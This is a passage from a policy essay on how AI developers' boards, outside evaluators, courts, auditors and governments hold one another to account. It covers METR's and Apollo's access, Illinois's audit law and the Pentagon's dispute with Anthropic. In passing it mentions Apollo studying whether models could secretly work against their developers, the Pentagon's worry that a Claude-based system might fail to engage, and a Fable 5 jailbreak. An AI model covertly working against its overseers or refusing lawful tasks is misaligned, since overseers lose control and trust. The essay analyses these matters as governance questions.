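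METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, is a more convincing choice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

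| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level, so if it disagrees with Anthropic about biological weapons, it needs Anthropic's permission to say so.

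METR has already published a disagreement with Anthropic, though in a separate study that began before Amodei's promise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

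Readers can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. A comply-or-explain rule would require a similar explanation, but no such rule entitled METR to one.

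Evaluators may also censor themselves. The nonprofit METR disclosed, in its account of an earlier project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. A formal right to publish doesn't remove that pressure, since an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be given access again.

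#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary considerably:

- **Apollo** has a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's own proposal.
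- **Transluce** will examine OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

According to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish criticism. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

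Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut short a safety test to meet a deadline. If Apollo has access to a written record of this, it can report the finding. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

The engineer might not speak to Apollo at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that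 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said the researchers had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

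These agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a regulator would most want an outsider to confirm. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it may still keep Altman's promise.

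### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were to advise the company and help define healthy ways of using AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). OpenAI had described the council before the launch in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, where it said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

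Within hours of the council's launch, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not told his staff beforehand. The council unanimously opposed the plan, according to a later Wall Street Journal report. Its members warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays one member's warning that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a reference to people who had taken their own lives after growing attached to the chatbot.

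The warning about minors was well founded. At one point OpenAI's age detection mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

OpenAI kept working on the feature, then postponed it indefinitely in early March 2026. It said that it wanted to focus on other products, and also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but insisted that adult mode was still coming. The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI's stated reasons don't show whether it did, and the company had no duty to answer the council's advice in writing.

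### Whether explaining changes the decision

The procedures differ most in what happens after the company receives the advice.

| Adviser | Who receives the advice | Written answer owed? | Does the board see it? | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, on policy | Meta's management and the public | Yes | Unclear | Public criticism |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's staff and the public | None announced | Unclear, though the trustees approve who reviews Risk Reports | A published disagreement |
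| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and, in part, the public | None announced | Unclear | A published disagreement, within limits |
| Well-being council | OpenAI | No | Unclear | Little, unless the advice leaks |

Meta's record is the only evidence here on whether a duty to explain works, and its support for the duty is modest at best. Meta did change cross-check, but it had asked for the review after damaging press reports, so it might have made some of the changes anyway. The number of recommendations it accepts is also weak evidence, because a company readily accepts advice it already agrees with. A clear success would be a recommendation that Meta refused, had trouble justifying its refusal of, and later adopted. The refusals over cross-check and hate speech are not known to have ended that way. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed adult mode without any duty to explain.

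A written answer still has some value as a record, because directors can't easily claim they didn't know about a warning they answered. The release summaries that California requires are a weaker record, since a vague summary may leave out the evaluator's advice. If a warning stops with management, the directors don't learn of it.

The duty would probably affect more decisions if the company had to answer before acting. Such a rule could have required Anthropic, before it released Claude Opus 4, either to have Apollo repeat its tests on the finished model or to give the directors and trustees a written reason for not doing so. Repeating the tests might have taken a few days. If Anthropic had chosen not to repeat them, management would have had to persuade the directors and trustees, who have some power over the company, that its own tests were good enough, and the trustees could have asked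 Apollo whether it agreed.

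## Who holds the board to account, and whether its decisions are legitimate

To hold a board to account, someone must be able to demand its reasons and impose consequences if those reasons are poor. An outside evaluator can't do this, because it can criticise a developer but can't punish it. Legitimacy is a separate matter. A decision is legitimate if the people it affects, including those who would have decided differently, have good reason to accept it.

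A board can be accountable without its decisions being legitimate, and the reverse. Stockholders could question directors about a delayed model and then vote them out, but this would give nobody outside the company a reason to accept the new directors' decisions. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and answer to almost nobody, but outsiders might still reasonably accept a decision that the trustees made openly, on good evidence and without a financial stake in it.

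### Stockholders

Only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires those suing to own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less.

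Anthropic's listing in November therefore made its directors much easier to sue. A hundred investors holding $20,000 of shares each would together meet the $2 million threshold. Before the listing, 2 percent of the company was worth at least $2.8 billion at the offer price of $83, even counting only the founders' shares. The threshold doesn't apply to other claims, such as an accusation that directors knowingly let the company break the law.

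Winning a lawsuit is much harder, because the statute protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest. One pension fund might complain that it lost money because Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and another that Anthropic conceded too much to get Fable 5 back online. Both would probably lose if the directors had studied the question and recorded their reasons. Some investors supported the refusal. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) listed the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility among the groups that had filed briefs in the dispute.

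Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years assessing how well it has promoted its public benefit. It has to publish the statement, or have an outsider certify its work toward that benefit, only if its charter or bylaws say so. A user who wants to know how Anthropic's directors weighed safety against revenue has no right to see the statement.

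### Attorneys general and courts

State attorneys general do not have to meet an ownership threshold. Rob Bonta of California could subpoena OpenAI's records and then sue the company, which is accountability in the full sense. But attorneys general can act only on a breach of the law or of an agreement like OpenAI's. Anthropic broke no law by refusing a contract condition, so a Californian who thought the refusal endangered soldiers could not expect Bonta to act. He also answers to California's voters and has no particular reason to protect a user in Kenya.

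Courts have so far done more to check the government than boards. A developer can ask a judge to strike down an order, and sometimes a customer can too, as Legion LegalTech tried to do over Fable 5. People with a weaker connection to the dispute can usually only offer the judge their views. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology did this in their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), which asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief supporting Anthropic. The people whose location data the Pentagon might analyse were not parties to the case.

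### Illinois's auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers when it enacted SB 315. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the rules on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must also assess the company's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

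The auditor's access is the most useful part. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A statutory auditor could therefore check the kind of conclusions that readers of METR's work on Anthropic can't, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. However, the public gets only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

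Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, might therefore have trouble qualifying. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants the job again next year has some reason to be lenient.

An audit could have helped when OpenAI and its critics disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex and what the company's framework required, because an outside auditor would have had to state whether OpenAI had substantially complied. But audits are annual, so the answer might have come months after the release. An auditor also has no particular reason to examine whether a board was right to accept or refuse a government's demand, unless the decision affected compliance with the law.

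Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and confirms that private citizens cannot sue under it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

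1. Technical and operational controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

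Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

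The fourth promise is the most relevant to boards, but the quoted text doesn't define independence. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of votes and can replace the board that the committee would belong to. At OpenAI, most members of the existing Safety and Security Committee also sit on the company's board. Both companies could keep the promise as written without making their committees much harder for management to influence.

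The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If an auditor reported that the company was breaking the law and the directors consciously ignored the report, a stockholder could use it against them. The promise itself remains unenforceable, and an auditor's warning about something dangerous but lawful could stay inside the company.

### People without a remedy

| Check | Legal force | Who can use it | Who has no remedy through it |
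|---|---|---|---|
| Suit over the balancing duty | Yes | Stockholders above the threshold | Users, employees without enough stock, the public |
| State attorneys general | Yes | The attorney general | Anyone whose case the office declines |
| Court review of a government order | Yes | The company and some directly affected customers | Most users and third parties |
| Audit under SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Illinois's attorney general | Private citizens |
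| White House accord | No | Nobody | Everyone outside the companies |

People outside the United States have the least recourse. When Fable 5 went offline, a customer in Toronto lost the product because of an American order that Canadian voters had no say in. The customer could complain to Anthropic or switch to another supplier, but Anthropic was bound by the order. A constitutional challenge might also fail at the first step. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California noted in her August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the target of a supply-chain designation may be a foreign actor without the due process right to notice and a hearing before the government takes something away.

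The European Commission can act for European users by forcing a developer to reduce a model's risks, but it can't cancel an American export order. Foreigners also gain little from Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance, since it covered only surveillance of Americans. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic's board has to answer to foreigners, which weakens both sides' claims to legitimacy.

### Should a board be able to refuse an elected government?

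Joel Thayer's brief for the America First Policy Institute, the only one that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, starts from the fact that nobody elected Anthropic's directors. Thayer writes that decisions about war must remain with officials "accountable to the President and the American people".

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. If that happened, a soldier who depended on the system would suffer the consequences of Anthropic's caution without having had any say in it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, celebrated the ruling by writing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

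This argument is strongest when a supplier can interfere with an operation after the sale, or when the government has no other supplier. Neither was clearly true in February. Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model that the military had already deployed, and Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. The government could still use another company's software to do everything the law allowed. If only one company could build a model with some essential ability, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the democratic objection would be much harder to answer.

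The objection also assumes that the demand carried the authority of an elected legislature, but Congress had not required AI companies to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth had put that condition in a memo and wanted to make it a contract term. A board can reject a secretary's contract terms without overruling Congress.

The simplest argument for the other side is that a supplier may decline to sell, which even Thayer accepts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had undermined this freedom, since a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*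 (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and says it increases uncertainty for contractors.

Dario Amodei's argument that the law lags behind AI is most persuasive when it concerns people who aren't party to the contract. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If so, an analyst could act lawfully and in good faith and still expose a stranger's private life. Voters can't easily punish a government for surveillance they don't know about, so a safeguard the supplier keeps in place may be their only protection until Congress acts.

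Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, also supported Anthropic's position and urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They and a group of Catholic theologians claimed that the company's position strengthened America's lead in AI and was consistent with Catholic teaching. Their support is some evidence that the refusal was reasonable, but it doesn't give the board any authority.

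The right to refuse a sale seems well founded as long as the government has other suppliers. But the same right protects a board with worse motives. Another company could refuse to let its model help enforce immigration or environmental law because its founder disliked the policy. People who welcomed Anthropic's refusal would have to accept those refusals too, or explain which reasons justify a refusal.

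How a board decides can make its refusal easier to accept. If Anthropic's directors had heard the Pentagon's case, consulted the trustees and published their reasons, critics could have argued with the board's reasons. Amodei's statement gave reasons, but the public can't tell whether they were the board's or only his.

### Should officials have to explain an order first?

Howard Lutnick's letter against Fable 5 contained no reasons, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to answer its security findings before designating the company. It's hard to see why a company or its users should accept decisions made this way. In the Northern District of California, Judge Lin relied on an August D.C. Circuit ruling on Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that ruling, unless the matter is especially urgent, the government must first notify the company, disclose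 its unclassified evidence and let the company answer at least in writing.

Retaliation is a more serious charge. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation it was reviewing. She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop someone criticising the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Companies that noticed this exchange might reasonably keep their safety concerns to themselves.

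The government's best defence is that it sometimes can't wait. If a model really might fail in combat, people could die during a week spent exchanging letters. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the "active military conflict" in April, as quoted by WFMD, and accepted the government's argument in September.

The facts of the Pentagon case don't support this very well. Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, but the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the National Law Review. If the department could take six months to remove the products, it could probably have spent a week hearing from Anthropic first. It could have paused new uses of Claude during that week.

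Officials may also have evidence they can't reveal. Lin thought this argument failed in her case because the government had filed its entire record publicly. The argument is more plausible for Fable 5, since officials reportedly suspected that people linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and explaining why might have exposed a source. Lutnick could still have told Anthropic, without revealing the evidence, that he was worried about who was using the model.

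David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic did have a financial conflict of interest, because it lost sales every day Fable 5 was offline and was also the main judge of whether the jailbreak mattered. Officials were right not to take its word. But Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, so officials' claims needed checking too. These conflicts are a reason to bring in someone independent, but they don't justify an order without an explanation.

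### Procedures that might have helped

Requiring written reasons would have burdened the government least and probably helped most with Fable 5. If Lutnick had added one page of reasons to his letter, Anthropic would have known whether he mainly objected to the jailbreak or to the companies using Mythos. It could then have offered to cut the list of Mythos users that weekend instead of spending days arguing about a classifier. Secret details could have gone in an annex for people with security clearance. A judge could also have reviewed the reasons, and Anthropic's directors could have discussed them.

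#### Recusal

Directors with a conflict of interest could also be required to recuse themselves. If the foundation's board had voted on restarting OpenAI's largest training run in August, a strict rule would have excluded six of the ten directors, who by Not For Private Gain's count have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The other four could have decided, but without much of the board's business experience. A narrower rule that excluded only directors whose own companies buy from OpenAI would have removed Bret Taylor and the heads of Nubank and BNY, leaving seven people to vote.

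#### Independent review of technical claims

The Pentagon's designation is the clearest case for an outside technical review. Lin concluded that it rested on a technical misunderstanding that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". An engineer with the right clearance could have checked within days whether the company had any access to a deployed model.

Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted by The Vanguard USA, the D.C. Circuit's majority excused the missing steps because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" his decision. But he would have had to rely openly on his distrust of Anthropic, and Congress and the courts could have judged him on that. A review works better if its findings go to someone other than the official who wants the order.

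#### Time limits

American courts already have a model for short emergency orders. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Under the same limit, Lutnick's order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, the day he partly restored access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 might have returned a few days earlier than it did.

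The bigger change would have been that Lutnick had to justify renewing the order. By then the government had spent two weeks examining the jailbreak, and he would have had to explain why Fable 5 was still too dangerous when Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was not. Officials could still renew orders routinely, so a court or an independent panel should approve any extension.

#### Later publication

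Some decisions need to be secret at first, but not permanently. In a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives officials early access to the models. Publishing the framework would at least let other developers and the public see what officials expect before the next release.

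Companies could also publish more. Suppose Anthropic had promised to disclose, six months after refusing any major government demand, whether its directors voted and what the trustees advised. The public would have learned by late August who approved the decision when it refused the Pentagon. Anthropic could have left out military details and legal advice. Directors might speak less frankly if they expected their votes to become public, so a short account of the decision would be better than full minutes.

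#### A statutory power to block releases

Congress could also give an agency the power to stop a dangerous model, with a legal test, a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic has argued for something like this. For now, the government relies on cooperation and pressure. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access to a model before its release fell from 90 days in an earlier draft of Trump's June order to a month in the final version. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, describes the policy as "working collaboratively with the private sector".

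If a statute had governed the release of GPT-5.6, officials who wanted to limit OpenAI's first customers would have had to identify a danger that met the legal test. A business they excluded could have appealed. A binding order would have given OpenAI's directors less freedom, but they would have known how long it could last and how to contest it.

Officials could use such a power against companies they dislike, and Lin's finding of retaliation shows that this risk is real. But the government has already shut down a model under export rules that were not written for that purpose. A statute that required an independent technical finding and quick court review would probably constrain officials more than those rules do, provided Congress also stopped them from using export law to get around it.

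A power over releases would not cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. To cover those tests, Congress would have to let inspectors stop dangerous tests and training runs too. The inspectors would then need regular access to a developer's unreleased models, and the developer's board would lose some control over research as well as sales.
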